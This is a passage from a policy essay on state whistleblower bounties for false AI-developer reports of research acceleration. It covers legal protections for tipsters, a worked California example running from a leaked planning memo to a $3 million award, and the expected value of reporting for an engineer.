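This works less well if the developer argues that its 2.4 was a mistake. Officials may then need to see the benchmark results and compute records behind the figure. But the developer would supply them, so it could ask for restrictions on who reads them.

Anonymous tipsters also need a lawyer they can safely show the evidence to. American courts already use lawyers with security clearances in cases involving classified information. A state could similarly vet a group of whistleblower lawyers and give them secure computers. The group would have to be fairly large and include lawyers who regularly oppose the government. Otherwise insiders might not trust them, and a few firms could control who can file a tip.

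The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials and lawyers also covers sealed court filings. It does not excuse breaking into files that the insider had no right to open, and it applies only to claims under trade-secret law, so a company could try suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement instead.

Insiders may also have to prove why they took the documents. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it could not yet tell whether he had taken them solely to report wrongdoing. A bounty could make that purpose harder to prove, since the company could argue that the insider wanted the money. The bounty law should therefore state that claiming an award does not forfeit the federal immunity. Only Congress could change that immunity, but a state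 could bar companies from using confidentiality agreements against tipsters.

### Whether staff would stop writing honest estimates

A bounty could lead a developer to keep its estimates off the record, and it could also affect whom the developer trusts to make them. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, modelled employers who turn down productive workers because they fear the workers will report a violation. A developer could similarly keep an outspoken researcher off the team that measures acceleration. There do not seem to be any studies of how often bounties lead to worse records.

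A developer can't easily do without these estimates, because it needs some idea of its research speed to decide how many people to hire, how much computing power to buy and when to announce its next model. But it could avoid stating a figure by putting only the resulting dates in its plans.

The law could require developers to estimate their acceleration every quarter by at least one prescribed method and keep the results for several years. A missing record would then be a violation that investigators could prove without knowing the true figure. However, the official estimate could become a formality written by lawyers, while the researchers' real views went unrecorded. Honest records would be less risky if companies could report several estimates and were protected from penalties when their staff merely disagreed.

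Congress dealt with a similar problem in medicine in 2005. It gave certain confidential analyses of medical errors legal protection, which usually keeps patients' lawyers from obtaining them, so that hospital staff could discuss mistakes frankly. Full protection would defeat a bounty for false AI reports, because it would hide the evidence that proves the violation. A narrower rule could let the state use internal estimates to check a developer's report, but stop investors and competitors from obtaining them from the state for their own lawsuits.

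### One scheme, from tip to payment

Suppose California adopted the rules above and kept the $1 million penalty. Large developers would report their acceleration estimates every quarter, and a levy on these developers would fund awards of at least $3 million. Each developer would also have to show its research staff the figures it filed, so that those who knew the internal estimates could tell whether the report left any out.

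On 15 April, a developer reports estimates of 1.4 and 1.7, and its head of research signs the report. In May, an engineer who manages computing power notices a planning memo from 2 April in which the head of research used an estimate of 2.4 to set the date of the next model. The engineer, who has access to the memo for work, takes one page to a vetted lawyer. On 1 June, the lawyer files the page under seal, without the engineer's name, along with a list of related documents.

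By 31 July the office decides the tip is credible. It orders the developer to hand over every document from that quarter that uses an acceleration estimate. The office makes the same demand of randomly chosen developers each quarter, so the order does not reveal that anyone has reported the company. Two technical reviewers read the documents on the company's premises and interview the head of research, who says 2.4 was a deliberately optimistic target, not an estimate.

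In January the reviewers conclude that the head of research did believe the figure, because the company had also used it to decide how many people to hire. The office orders a corrected report, and the Attorney General sues for the penalty. The engineer gives the office a name, swears that nobody else involved will share the award, and receives $3 million within 90 days. If the office had not decided by the following June, the engineer could have asked a judge for permission to sue.

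When deciding whether to report, the engineer might have estimated a one-in-four chance of payment. After a lawyer's fee of one third, the expected award would have been $500,000 before tax. That is more than the $400,000 expected loss with good protection, but only half the $1 million expected loss without it.

The weakest step is the reviewers' decision about what the head of research believed. If reviewers wrongly accepted the company's explanation in half the sound cases, the chance of payment would fall to one in eight and the expected award to $250,000. That would not cover the engineer's expected loss, even with good protection. California would need reviewers who could tell a real estimate from an optimistic target, and to hire them it would have to compete with what AI developers pay.
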